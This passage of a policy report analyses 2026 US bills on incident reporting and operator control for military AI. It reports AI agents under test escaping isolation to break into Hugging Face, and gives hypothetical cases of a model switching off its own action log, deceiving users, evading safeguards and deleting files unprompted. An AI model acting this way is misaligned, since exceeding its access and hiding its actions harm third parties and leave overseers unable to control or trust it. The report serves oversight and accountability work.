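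A closing provision describes section 4577 as temporary, until the technologies mature enough to need less direct oversight, but sets no expiry date. It also states that the section is not intended to prevent rapid deployment in a crisis or war. A commander might cite this to delay a safety review in wartime, but it gives little excuse for not reporting, because filing a report doesn't stop anyone from using a weapon.

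### The Coons–Reed duty to keep a way of stopping

Most of section 4577 also appears, often word for word, in Coons and Reed's bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill does not create a repository or define an incident. It is relevant because it sets rules about control, and a breach of a rule is easier to recognise than a vague loss of control.

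The central rule requires the department to design and deploy its systems so that operators keep "a means for human intervention to disengage or deactivate" any deployed system that shows unintended or illegal behaviour. They must also be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences. Since nobody knows beforehand which weapon will misbehave, every covered weapon needs a means of intervention. The bill does not specify whether that means must survive enemy jamming or how fast it must work, so a button that takes effect after a minute would arguably comply.

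The committee's version keeps this rule and adds detail. Commanders or operators should be able to end the use of force at every stage of a mission, and to take manual control if an enemy jams or deceives the system. But the department must provide these features only "to the maximum extent practicable" and when they suit the system's design. A missile that cannot receive orders after launch could therefore comply. This is realistic, since some useful weapons work that way, but it also means that how much control the law requires depends on how the designer builds the system.

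Both versions require senior officials to verify, before development starts, that a system will complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If the designers can't ensure that, the system must break off the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. Much of this language comes from Directive 3000.09, the department's existing policy on autonomous weapons. The bills would make it law, so the department could no longer change it on its own.

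### Two risk levels

The Coons–Reed bill sorts weapons into two levels by the risk to life or safety if they fail to act as designed. Level 1 weapons pose little or no risk, and Level 2 weapons pose a moderate to high risk. The bill calls these "levels of human judgment", although they measure danger rather than how much judgment a person must exercise. The base-defence gun would be Level 2. A weapon with a low but real risk fits neither description well.

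AI capabilities have a separate pair of levels. A capability reaches Level 2 if it uses personal data protected by federal privacy or health-records law, or if its failure would severely affect the department's ability to perform the mission. The test does not consider civilian harm. On a strict reading, software that misidentifies one lorry in a thousand could stay at Level 1 because it might still serve the battalion well, even though each mistake could kill someone.

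In the Coons–Reed version, the levels have few consequences beyond a privacy assessment for the higher level of AI capability. The committee made the levels matter more by applying the full list of testing requirements to Level 2 and only the relevant ones to Level 1. The level doesn't affect whether anyone must report an incident in either version. That seems right, because the level reflects what officials expected before the weapon went into service, and an incident may be the first sign that they were wrong.

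### The exemptions

Both versions exempt ten categories from the policy, the control rules and the reviews. The most important are unarmed platforms, autonomous systems that are not weapons, operator-supervised weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks and target objects, not people, and similar weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles. Mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand are also exempt.

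The duty to keep a means of disengagement would therefore not cover the gun, which defends against sudden attack, or the surveillance drone, which is unarmed. This changes little for the gun, since an operator can by definition override an "operator-supervised" weapon. Exempting the drone leaves a gap, because control faults are safest to find on unarmed machines.

In the committee's version, the exemptions waive only the first three subsections of section 4577, and the repository is in a later one. If the gun counts as lethal, its crew would therefore have to report a failed cancel button even though the law did not require the button. That may be an accident of drafting, but it is a good result. Defensive guns are exempted because reviews could delay their response to incoming rockets, and a report written the next morning would not cause that delay.

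The versions differ on the tenth exemption. Coons and Reed's version would allow a weapon to operate without continuous human monitoring if the Secretary found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, told Congress, and met no objection from a defence committee within 30 days. The committee's version replaced this with an exemption for weapons that home in on a target that a person has individually designated, provided the weapon doesn't choose among possible targets. It also changed the policy's "continuous and rigorous human oversight" to "appropriate human oversight".

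### The HALO Act and unintended engagements

Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), or HALO Act, reached the armed services committee on 8 June. It defines an unintended engagement, a term the other Senate texts use but do not define, as a use of force that damages "persons or objects that human operators did not intend to be the targets". The definition includes collateral damage (harm to people or things near a target) beyond what the law of armed conflict, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

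The second part helps with a case that the House draft leaves unclear, in which a commander approves a lawful strike on a rocket launcher and expects it to injure people next door. The better reading is that expected, lawful injuries fall outside the term and excessive ones fall inside it. If the opening words were read alone, the strike would be an unintended engagement because those people were not the targets, and there would be no reason to mention excessive collateral damage separately.

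The definition of an unintended engagement depends on what operators meant to target, but it does not settle whether a mistaken belief counts. This makes the lorry a difficult case, because the officer intended to hit that vehicle but believed it was a launcher. The definition also requires damage, so the cancelled shot at the survey drone does not qualify. A reporting duty triggered by the term would exclude every near miss, but the HALO Act does not use the term that way. It uses it mainly to set design and monitoring duties.

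One such duty is to keep each weapon the Act covers within a designated time, area and set of targets. The Act covers autonomous weapons and also semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that a person has chosen, if they use AI to generate, recommend or engage targets. If a weapon can't complete an attack within those limits, it must terminate the attack. Preparation for the attack can't start again until an operator and a commander have evaluated what happened, assessed deficiencies and recommended changes.

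If an armed drone has 20 minutes to destroy a launcher inside a marked square, and the launcher drives out after 18 minutes, the Coons–Reed wording lets the drone ask its operator for new instructions and continue if she gives them. Under the HALO Act, the drone has to break off, and two people must complete an evaluation before it can continue. The stricter rule protects against a tired operator who approves every request. But it also treats a target's ordinary movement as a fault, and the launcher may fire before anyone has written recommendations. A rule that required termination only when the weapon itself was about to exceed its limits, and quick approval otherwise, would keep most of the protection.

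The Act also requires clear procedures for operators to "activate, terminate, and disable all weapon system functions". If an uncrewed platform loses contact, the Act prohibits the weapon from selecting and attacking anything that an authorised operator had not already selected. This addresses a jammed radio more directly than a disengage criterion can, because the weapon must not attack new targets even if the order to stop never arrives.

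### Incidents under the HALO Act

The HALO Act provides for its own repository under the department's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Its wording is close to the committee's. It covers operational incidents, weapon failures and unintended behaviour, but it omits near misses and does not expressly require anyone to submit a report.

A separate report to Congress every six months would have to describe "critical incidents" in significant operational uses of AI. These include civilian deaths and injuries and damage to civilian objects. The farmer's case would appear there, whereas the House's annual report would describe individual cases only when a member of the US armed forces died or was injured. The accounting also covers any AI that the department uses, not only weapons. Of the House bill and the three Senate bills, the HALO Act is the strongest on civilian harm.

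The Act's exceptions resemble those of Coons and Reed. It exempts some defensive systems when there is too little time for a person to approve each shot, provided that death or serious injury is not foreseeable. It lists systems that defend against rockets, shells and missiles, and then "unmanned aircraft systems". Schiff probably meant defences against drones, but the wording covers the drones themselves. Even under the likelier reading, the base-defence gun might lose its exemption after the wreckage injured a soldier, because serious injury would then be foreseeable. As in the committee's bill, the exceptions do not apply to the section that contains the repository.

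### Ten seconds without an answer

Suppose a driverless vehicle is crossing a training ground at 36 kilometres an hour when its operator sends a stop command. The vehicle drives on for ten seconds, covering 100 metres, before it stops. Nobody is near it and nothing breaks. The vehicle could be an unarmed supply truck or an armed vehicle that can choose and attack targets by itself.

| Text | Unarmed supply truck | Armed autonomous vehicle |
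|---|---|---|
| House draft, May | Only if it broke an approved limit or could foreseeably have caused significant harm | Same test, but potential harm is easier to show |
| House text, June | Probably, under the disengage or control criterion | Probably, on the same grounds |
| Senate bill | No, outside the section's scope | Yes, as unintended or anomalous behaviour, unless the delay is normal |
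| Coons–Reed bill | No duty to report | No duty to report, though the delay may show a design problem |
| HALO Act | Probably not | Within the repository's subject, but with no express duty to report |

The June House text looks clearest, but it raises two doubts. A "stop" order to a moving truck may not count as a "disengage command", a phrase that suggests breaking off an attack. It is also unclear whether a late response counts as a failure to respond. Someone who wanted to avoid reporting a vehicle that stopped after ten seconds could argue that it did respond, but by that reasoning a vehicle that stopped after an hour would not have to be reported either. A drafter could prevent this argument by adding "within the time specified for the system", which would also require someone to specify a time.

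The Senate wording avoids this problem for the armed vehicle, because the crew needs to know only that the vehicle normally stops within, say, two seconds. The wording does not cover the truck, even if both vehicles run the same driving software and the truck has shown the fault every week for a year. The repository would receive its first report only when the fault appeared on the armed vehicle.

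### Whether "raises concerns" is a usable standard

The House's other new criterion covers a system that operates in a way that "raises concerns regarding system control and autonomy". It would probably include the ten-second delay if the disengage criterion did not, but people may not be able to apply it consistently.

There is a good argument for open wording, because legislators cannot list every strange thing that a machine may do. Suppose the truck stops promptly when told and then starts moving again by itself 30 seconds later. It responded to the command, harmed nobody and, if its approval papers never considered the possibility, broke no limit, but any driver would still want someone to look into it.

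The Senate's "anomalous" would cover the restart, at least on a weapon. "Raises concerns" covers more only when a machine behaves exactly as its makers intended. For example, the designers may have programmed the truck to finish any manoeuvre before stopping, and the manual may give ten seconds as the normal delay. The delay would not be anomalous, but a crew that drives near other soldiers would have reason to think the design is unsafe, and a standard based on concern would let them report it.

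As a compulsory standard, however, it depends on the observer's state of mind. Suppose two transport companies with identical trucks each see 12 late stops a month. One has new drivers, who find the delays alarming and report all 12. The other has worked with the trucks for a year and reports none. After another year the new drivers are used to the delay as well, and the number of reported incidents falls to zero even though the software and the risk have not changed.

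Enforcement would also be difficult. An officer who ignored a serious fault could say that nobody was concerned at the time, and a person who distrusts all autonomous machines could find every normal journey concerning.

The Senate bill uses the idea of concern better in two places. Its protected channel lets operators raise concerns about reliability and controls, while its compulsory categories describe events. Section 1634, which applies to large AI suppliers, uses the phrase "materially concerning model behavior" and gives examples that readers can compare an event with, such as evading safeguards and acting autonomously without authorisation.

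If Congress wants to keep the House criterion compulsory, it could base it on whether a trained operator would reasonably doubt that people could direct or stop the system. Both transport companies could apply that test to a 100-metre overrun and reach the same answer, however used to such overruns their drivers had become.

### Where the two defence bills stood in December

Neither chamber's definition had become law by 3 December 2026. The year-end package that Rosenberg and Rainey described was still under negotiation, so there was no final wording to compare with the House's criteria or the Senate's categories.

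Congress could enact both provisions, since they don't contradict each other and would create separate sections of title 10, section 2224b in the House bill and section 4577 in the Senate bill. If an armed vehicle ignored a stop command, the incident might then require two reports, under two definitions, to two systems. The department could reduce the duplication with a single form, but an officer would still have to know that the House programme may require a corrective plan and the Senate repository does not.

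Enacting only one provision would have a larger effect. The House programme alone would still cover the supply truck, the surveillance drone, the department's chatbots and vulnerabilities that have not yet caused an event. But the law would have no explicit category for a wrong target that nobody attacked, and older automatic weapons could again be excluded on the argument that they are not AI. The Senate repository alone would make those weapons easier to include, but it would leave almost every unarmed system out of the compulsory record.

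The Senate committee's bill already contains Schiff's wording for the repository and his requirement to keep records of how a system chose its targets, but not his definition of unintended engagement or his accounting of civilian harm. The Coons–Reed and HALO bills, like the defence bills, will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass them first or put their provisions into another law.

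## Incidents that AI suppliers would have to report under the Gillibrand bill

On 2 June 2026, Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), or S. 4656, which would require AI suppliers to report incidents to the Department of Defense. Suppliers may notice incidents that military personnel would probably miss, such as the theft of the model behind a headquarters chatbot. Most of the bill limits what the department may do with AI, and it would ban the use of AI to select nuclear targets. Section 5 covers reporting. The bill defines a "covered incident" by listing seven kinds of event, whereas the House bill uses general criteria.

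### Which companies and which models

The reporting duty would apply to any company that develops or provides a "frontier artificial intelligence model" to the department under a contract. The bill defines a frontier model as a large-scale model that the Secretary of Defense has designated as significant for national security, whereas people in the industry use "frontier" for the most capable general-purpose models. The bill sets no deadline for designating a model, so a Secretary who disliked the reporting duty could keep it from taking effect by designating none.

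The base-defence gun's recogniser and the supply truck's driving software would almost certainly fall outside the definition, because neither is a general-purpose or very large model. A better example of a model it might cover is a large language model that a brigade headquarters uses to summarise reports and draft orders.

A company that meets the definition must report incidents relating to any model it has developed, trained, fine-tuned, hosted or provided, not only the models it sells to the department. For example, it must report the theft of an experimental model that no soldier has ever used. This seems reasonable, because the same staff and security measures probably protect the models the department uses.

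The bill would require the Secretary to put a reporting clause into new contracts from 30 days after enactment and into existing ones within 90 days. Section 5 sets no fine, but a company that ignored the clause would be in breach of contract. The section also lacks the House programme's protection for contractors who report in good faith, and one copy of each report would go to the contracting officer who manages the company's contract. Companies may take seriously the risk that a report will be held against them. The department designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk this year in a dispute over how the department could use the company's models, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*.

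### The seven categories

The examples in this table are imaginary. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

| Category | Example | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights, or unauthorised access to them | An engineer copies the headquarters model to a laptop and resigns | 72 hours |
| Attempts by a foreign adversary to reach sensitive information or systems | A foreign agent poses as a recruiter to get an employee's password | 72 hours |
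| Compromise of the supply chain | An attacker hides code in a software library that the company uses for training | 72 hours |
| Poisoning or unauthorised alteration of data, instructions, filters or monitoring | Someone slips false pages into the manuals that the model consults | 72 hours |
| Material vulnerability | A tester finds a way for outsiders to rewrite the model's instructions | 7 days |
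| Materially concerning model behaviour | The model switches off the log of its own actions | 7 days |
| Any incident for which the Secretary decides that timely notice is necessary | The Secretary asks for notice of long outages | None stated |

Apart from model behaviour and the Secretary's own category, the list covers computer security. Basumallik and colleagues explain that the defence act for fiscal year 2026 already requires the department to develop security standards for AI contractors, covering insider threats, data poisoning and tampering, and to weigh the standards' benefits against how much they would slow AI down. The Gillibrand bill would also require suppliers to report security failures, and section 5 has no similar balancing test.

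The reporting thresholds vary by category. A supply-chain compromise counts only if it could reasonably affect the model or system that the department receives, but the poisoning category has no such limit. If an engineer edits the headquarters model's standing instructions without permission and reverses the change ten minutes later, the company must still report an "unauthorized alteration" within 72 hours.

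The foreign-adversary category covers attempts as well as successes, so every deceptive email from a foreign intelligence service might need a report. The company would first have to work out who sent it, which can take longer than three days. The bill doesn't define "foreign adversary". IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models* mentions a former Google engineer who was convicted in January of economic espionage for stealing confidential AI information to benefit businesses in China. If such a thief took technical secrets but no model weights, the theft category would not apply. The foreign-adversary category would apply only if stealing for a foreign business counts as acting on behalf of an adversary.

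Some events fit two categories with different deadlines. For example, a weakness that would let an outsider copy a model's weights is a vulnerability relating to theft, which the company must report within 72 hours. It is also a material vulnerability that could permit "extraction", which the company must report within seven days. A careful company would use the shorter deadline.

### When the seven days begin

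For vulnerabilities and model behaviour, the reporting period starts when the company discovers something that the Secretary's guidance specifies or that "a reasonable person would deem likely to be material". The reasonable person is an imaginary sensible observer whose judgement the law uses in place of the company's own. If engineers find that the headquarters model has switched off its log and decide that it doesn't matter, the reporting period has still started if a reasonable person would think it likely to be material.

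This standard is firmer than the House's "raises concerns", but it leaves open how much the reasonable person knows about AI. Someone who has tested many models may recognise a false log entry as an attempt to hide an action, while a layperson might take it for a typing error.

The Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's summary, *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill To Regulate The Pentagon's Use* (2026), starts the seven days later than the bill does, when the company discovers that the issue is material. Suppose the company notices the missing log on 1 March and finishes investigating on 1 April. The report would be due on 8 March under the bill's wording, provided a reasonable person would already have thought the matter likely to be material, but it could wait until 8 April under the summary's. The bill's wording is better because it doesn't let a company delay its report by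 investigating slowly. Under either wording, a company that monitors its models badly will discover fewer issues and so report fewer.

The Secretary would have 90 days from enactment to issue guidance with examples of covered incidents and factors for judging whether an incident is material. Since new contracts would contain the clause from day 30, some companies might have to report for two months without examples. The guidance could make more behaviours reportable, but it couldn't excuse a company from reporting something that a reasonable person would think likely to be material.

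Each report would have to assess the incident's effect on the department's missions, as far as the company knows it. The company will often know little, because it may not be able to see what an officer on one of the department's classified networks asked its model to do. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that eight companies agreed in May to put their models on those networks.

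The Secretary would then have seven days to notify the armed services committees of the House and Senate. Congress could therefore hear about a stolen model within ten days of its discovery and about alarming behaviour within fourteen, whereas the House programme would give it yearly totals. (The text that Gillibrand's office published ties this duty to reports under subsection (b), which deals with guidance. The reports are in subsection (c), so the reference looks like a slip.)

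### Behaviour the department already knows about

The behaviour category covers both what a model does, such as deceiving users, evading safeguards or taking "unauthorized autonomous action", and what it is able to do. The capabilities it lists include a materially increased capability for cyber offence and capabilities related to chemical or biological weapons. If the company trains a new version that is much better at breaking into computers, it has a covered incident, even though nothing has gone wrong and most people wouldn't call it an incident. The department has good reason to want this information before it connects the new version to a network.

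Behaviour counts as a reportable incident only "when such behavior was not previously disclosed to the Department". Without this condition, a supplier might have to report the same known weakness repeatedly. The condition also encourages companies to disclose faults early, since they would not have to report those faults later.

The bill's word "behavior" leaves unclear how specific a disclosure must be to excuse the company from reporting an incident. Suppose the company's manual warns that the headquarters model "may take steps the user did not request". In March the model sends a draft order to the wrong unit, and in June it deletes a folder of intelligence reports. If that general warning covers both events, the company has to report neither. If a disclosure has to describe the particular conduct, the company has to report both. The second reading serves the bill's purpose much better.

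It is also unclear what counts as telling the department. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that President Trump's executive order of 2 June directs agencies to set up a voluntary system for developers to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days. If government testers discover a fault during that period, this may not count as disclosure by the company, and the Department of Defense may not know about the fault if the testers work for another department.

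### The Hugging Face break-in

An incident in July 2026 shows how the behaviour category might work. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models, although they were supposed to be isolated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described the break-in in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). The incident led Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, to seek to add language on containing AI models to a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

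OpenAI was one of the eight companies that signed agreements in May. If the bill had been law and the Secretary had designated a model that OpenAI supplied, the company would very probably have had to report the event, because attacking another company without permission is unauthorised autonomous action, and the bill has no exception for tests or for models that the department doesn't use. The House programme would probably not have covered the event, because it applies to AI systems within the department.

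The deadline is less certain. The theft category includes a model's attempts to gain unauthorised access to systems that contain model weights, and Hugging Face stores many weights. The 72-hour limit would apply if the agents tried to enter any system that held them. Otherwise OpenAI would have had seven days.

The reporting deadline also depends on the date of discovery. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If that finding counts as the discovery, OpenAI's report under the bill would have been due on 23 or 27 July. The bill does not address whether a company should have found out sooner.

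If the same model broke into a different company in October, then on a broad reading the second break-in would not be a new covered incident, because OpenAI would already have told the department about this behaviour. The bill requires updates on an incident when "material new information becomes available", and a second victim would surely qualify. But that duty applies only if there was a covered incident to update. If OpenAI had first disclosed the tendency in a manual, it might not have to send the department either a report or an update.

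### A list compared with general criteria

A list of reportable incidents helps suppliers prepare. Security staff can set an alarm for unusual copying of weights, and testers can run the same hacking test on every new model. Two companies that suffer the same theft will both know they have to report it. Under the House criteria, they would have to judge whether the theft caused the department "operational, safety, or security harm", which they may be unable to tell.

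A list can cover only the incidents its drafters thought of. Suppose an update makes the headquarters model drop the last row of long tables, so a unit sets out with too little fuel. Nobody has attacked the model, and it hasn't deceived anyone or evaded a safeguard. The House draft would cover the event directly, as degraded mission performance. The Gillibrand bill would cover it only through the general words at the end of the behaviour category, "other behavior that poses a significant risk" to the department's operations. Those words are the least predictable part of the bill, and they leave a supplier with much the same uncertainty as the House text.

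The Secretary's power to add incidents helps with faults that recur, but somebody has to tell the Secretary about the first one.

The Gillibrand bill has a more serious gap when a known fault causes harm. Suppose the company warned the department before the sale that the model swaps two digits in about one map reference in 500. The headquarters handles 40 references a day, so it gets a wrong one about every 12 or 13 days, and for months someone always catches it. Then a wrong reference goes unnoticed into an artillery order, and shells kill a farmer. Under the House text, this looks like unintended safety harm, whatever the company said beforehand. The relevant category in the Gillibrand bill excludes it because the company had disclosed the behaviour, and a more candid disclosure makes the exclusion clearer. No other category applies unless the Secretary has asked for such reports.

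The company might never learn of the farmer's death anyway. Other parts of the bill cover "high-consequence" uses of AI, which include support for lethal targeting. They would require the department to keep logs, monitor systems after deployment and have procedures for passing "significant incidents" up for human review. But the bill doesn't define "significant incident" or create a central record of such incidents, so other units that use the same model might not learn of the death either.

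Congress could keep most of the benefit of the disclosure exception while limiting it to behaviour that has caused no harm and whose frequency and likely consequences the company has described. A list of incidents still suits suppliers better than soldiers, because a supplier can often identify a theft or a poisoned dataset, while a crew usually sees only the effects. The best arrangement would probably be a list for companies and general criteria for military units.

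### Reactions and status

Early reactions focused on the bill's limits on weapons. Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026) called the bill laudable but saw a conflict with military demand, because engineers expect targeting systems to go from 400 targets to 5,000, more than people can review. That growth also matters for reporting, since a fault that affects one target in 500 would affect about ten in 5,000. Arms control experts who spoke to Responsible Statecraft welcomed this and similar bills, though some warned that workarounds could make them ineffective. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, see important gaps in Congress's proposals for protecting civilians. The bill's list of covered incidents has such a gap, since none of its categories mentions harm to a civilian.

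The Senate referred S. 4656 to its Armed Services Committee, which soon put part of it into the annual defence bill. *Gillibrand Highlights Wins In FY2027 Defense Bill* (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026) describes that part as a requirement to report attempts to steal or compromise the department's AI models. The summary doesn't mention model behaviour, but section 1634 of the defence bill, which covers large AI suppliers, does.

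On 29 September Gillibrand and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced a narrower bill, S. 5601. It uses dollar thresholds instead of the Secretary's designation to decide which companies are covered, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). To be covered, a company would need AI contracts with the department worth at least $100 million in total. It would also need to have spent $1 billion on AI research over three years, or to use a model from a company that had. Suppliers would confirm their information at least every 90 days. Vincent reports that this information would include past evasions of safeguards and unprompted autonomous actions.

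Accounts of the new bill's deadlines differ. Vincent says suppliers would have 72 hours to report incidents such as stolen weights and seven days to report vulnerabilities and worrying conduct, in words very close to Gillibrand's June summary of the earlier bill. The Vanguard USA, which cites the official text, says a 72-hour limit applies to anything that presents an "acute national security risk". If that is right, the sponsors have moved from listing the most urgent incidents towards defining them by a general criterion.

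In June, Texas congressman Jackson proposed a House amendment that would offer AI contractors voluntary guidance on insider threats but would not require them to report anything. Both Gillibrand bills, like the others, will lapse at the end of the current Congress if it doesn't act on them. The reporting duty could become law most directly through section 1634, if that section survives negotiations over the year-end package.

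## Loss of operator control in Pentagon rules and in practice

A crew often discovers a fault when a machine does not do what they told it to do. The House text of June has two criteria for that situation, one on disengage commands and one on "system control and autonomy", but it does not define what either covers. The Department of Defense has had its own rules on the subject since November 2012, when it issued Directive 3000.09. In January 2023 it replaced the directive with a revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which governs how the department designs, tests and approves weapons. Several of the bills borrow the directive's vocabulary, but it does not create a central record of failures or require crews to report them.

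### Failure and unintended engagement

The directive defines a failure as an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or an inability to perform as intended or designed. Its list of possible causes includes coding errors, human error, degraded communications, jamming, decoys and unexpected situations on the battlefield. The first version, from 2012, had an almost identical list, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time.

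Under this definition, a weapon can fail even if nothing in it is broken. If an enemy jams the radio that carries the operator's orders, the weapon has lost an intended function. The House criteria are harder to apply to jamming because each starts with something the AI system does.

The word "perceived" is also useful. If the screen of the base-defence gun freezes and the crew wrongly believe that the gun has stopped responding to their commands, the event still counts as a failure. This makes sense because a crew who think they have lost control may switch off a working gun during an attack. Counting perceived failures also means that nobody has to diagnose the fault before calling the event a failure.

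The directive and the HALO Act define an unintended engagement in nearly the same way. The directive's definition covers force against people or objects that "commanders or operators" did not intend to target, while the HALO Act's mentions only operators.

The directive treats failures mainly as a possible cause of unintended engagements. It defines minimising failure as reducing such engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and expressly rejects removing all risk by never firing. An armed drone that strays off course without attacking anything has failed, but it has not caused an unintended engagement, which is what the directive mainly aims to prevent.

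The directive's limits on the time and area of an attack, which reappear in the Coons–Reed bill, have the same focus. A weapon that can't stay within them must end the attack or get further input from an operator. Getting input requires a working link, so if the weapon's radio is jammed, it must stop attacking. But the rule covers only attacks, not movement, so a drone that crosses a border without firing its missiles does not break it.

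The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons. It therefore does not cover the supply truck that took ten seconds to stop or the battalion's surveillance drone.

Senior officials must review and approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. At the second stage, they must check that someone will monitor the weapon for changes in its surroundings, data or use that could contribute to failures. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, do not need the review. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some of these weapons can operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous. Operator control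 over such a weapon depends on its users following instructions, and a wrong setting could remove that control.

### The governable principle

In February 2020 the Secretary of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI, which the directive repeats. One of them, "governable", requires the department to design AI that does its intended job and can notice and prevent harmful side effects. The design must also provide "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

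Disengaging a system means making it stop what it is doing, while deactivating it means switching it off. The difference matters for a drone in flight, which would fall if switched off.

The principle does not specify who must have these abilities. It could mean that the department must be able to stop the system, or that the AI must be able to stop itself. Under the second reading, software that shuts down when it detects its own fault would comply even if the operator had no way to stop it. The Coons–Reed bill removes this ambiguity by requiring "a means for human intervention".

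The principle has the force of a directive for weapons but carries less weight elsewhere. In 2021 the department issued a memo with six related tenets on responsible AI, which encourage real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed a review of the tenets for the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, described the document as a memo and not a department instruction, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps teach the tenets had authority to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026.

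### Whether the directive has changed in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Secretary of Defense to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). In late July, Just Security still described the update as pending. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline, so the 2023 wording may be out of date.

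The update might draw on two definitions in the memorandum. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". This covers more than the ability to stop a system, because an operator has to see what a machine is doing to correct it. The definition of AI incident response covers degraded performance and lost or leaked data, including cases caused by malfunctions and attacks. A drone that ignores a recall order but still sends perfect images does not fit that definition well.

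The memorandum also directs agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on. The military reason is obvious, but if a supplier notices a dangerous fault in software that forty units are using, it can't switch the software off itself. It has to persuade someone in the government to act, and the fault continues until they do.

Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's May draft would require a further revision within a year of the bill becoming law. It would make three changes that bear on control:

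- The rules would extend to software that supports or materially influences decisions to use force, such as programs that recommend targets.
- They would include "realistic and combat-effective requirements for operator intervention, override mechanisms, and operational resilience".
- They would have to deal with weapons and software in temporary or conditional use, including who must receive notice.

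The extension to software is the largest change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues for going further and treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system. The draft keeps such software in a separate category, which seems sensible because a means of intervention that suits a missile may be useless for a program that produces a list.

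The words "realistic and combat-effective" leave the department much freedom. It could cite them to require a stop command that survives jamming, or to exempt a weapon from having one because the enemy would jam it. Section 1513 does not define a loss of control or require anyone to report one. Until the end of 2032, its twice-yearly reports to Congress would show which systems officials had approved, restricted or suspended. A suspension might suggest that something had gone wrong, but the draft would not require the department to explain what.

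### Four ways to lose control

People use "loss of control" for at least four different events. The operator's command may never reach the machine. The machine may receive the command but not carry it out, or carry it out too late. The operator may also never send a command, because nothing indicated a problem. Three log entries are enough to distinguish these four events.

| Event | Operator sent a command | Machine received it | Machine carried it out |
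|---|---|---|---|
| Undelivered command | Yes | No | No |
| Unexecuted command | Yes | Yes | No |
| Late execution | Yes | Yes | Yes, but too late |
| Unsent command | No | No | No |

An investigator needs the logs from both the machine and the control station. The operator's log alone can't show whether a command never reached the machine or arrived but wasn't executed. The fix is a better radio in the first case and better software in the second. If the machine has sunk, investigators may never learn which problem occurred.

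It is easy to underestimate how far a boat travels before its operator can cut the engine. Suppose a boat is moving at 20 metres a second towards a swimmer 50 metres ahead. The operator takes 1.5 seconds to react, the signal takes half a second to arrive, and the software takes another second to cut the engine. The boat covers 60 metres in those three seconds, so it reaches the swimmer before the engine stops, even though every part of the chain worked. The log would record only the 1.5 seconds between the command and its execution, in which the boat covered 30 metres, because the operator's reaction came before the command.

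Under the directive, an "operator-supervised" weapon must let people stop an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", so whether a stop comes too late depends on the damage. The same three-second delay is harmless on an empty sea and unacceptable near a swimmer. This standard is reasonable for designers, who have to consider where the weapon will be used. It is less useful to a crew, who would have to imagine the damage before they could decide whether a slow stop was a failure.

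Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, instead wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and an exclusion for time-critical defences. A fixed number is easy to check, but a law would have to specify what the five seconds include. If a cancel command needs 1.5 seconds to take effect, the operator has only 3.5 seconds to look at the target and decide.

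An unsent command is the hardest of the four events to notice. If the boat's camera feed freezes on open water for 40 seconds, the boat travels 800 metres in that time. The operator could stop it at any moment but sees no reason to. A model that fails without warning also gives the operator no reason to intervene. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that a targeting model trained in one region can produce confident but wrong outputs in another, and that neither operators nor current systems reliably detect the errors.

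The department may not be well placed to catch such failures and order a system to stop. KJZZ reports that the Government Accountability Office surveyed ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. Six had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The evidence is limited because the department has more than 300 AI projects, and some of the ten projects surveyed were at an early stage.

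An operator who sends no command because the screen is frozen seems to have lost control even if the button works, since the operator has no way of knowing when to press it. If the operator had a working button but slept through an alarm, the unsent command does not seem to be a loss of control. The House's disengage criterion would miss both cases because it requires the system to have failed to respond to a command. The Senate committee's bill at least requires weapons to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and a means of intervention, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

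### When a lost link triggers a planned response

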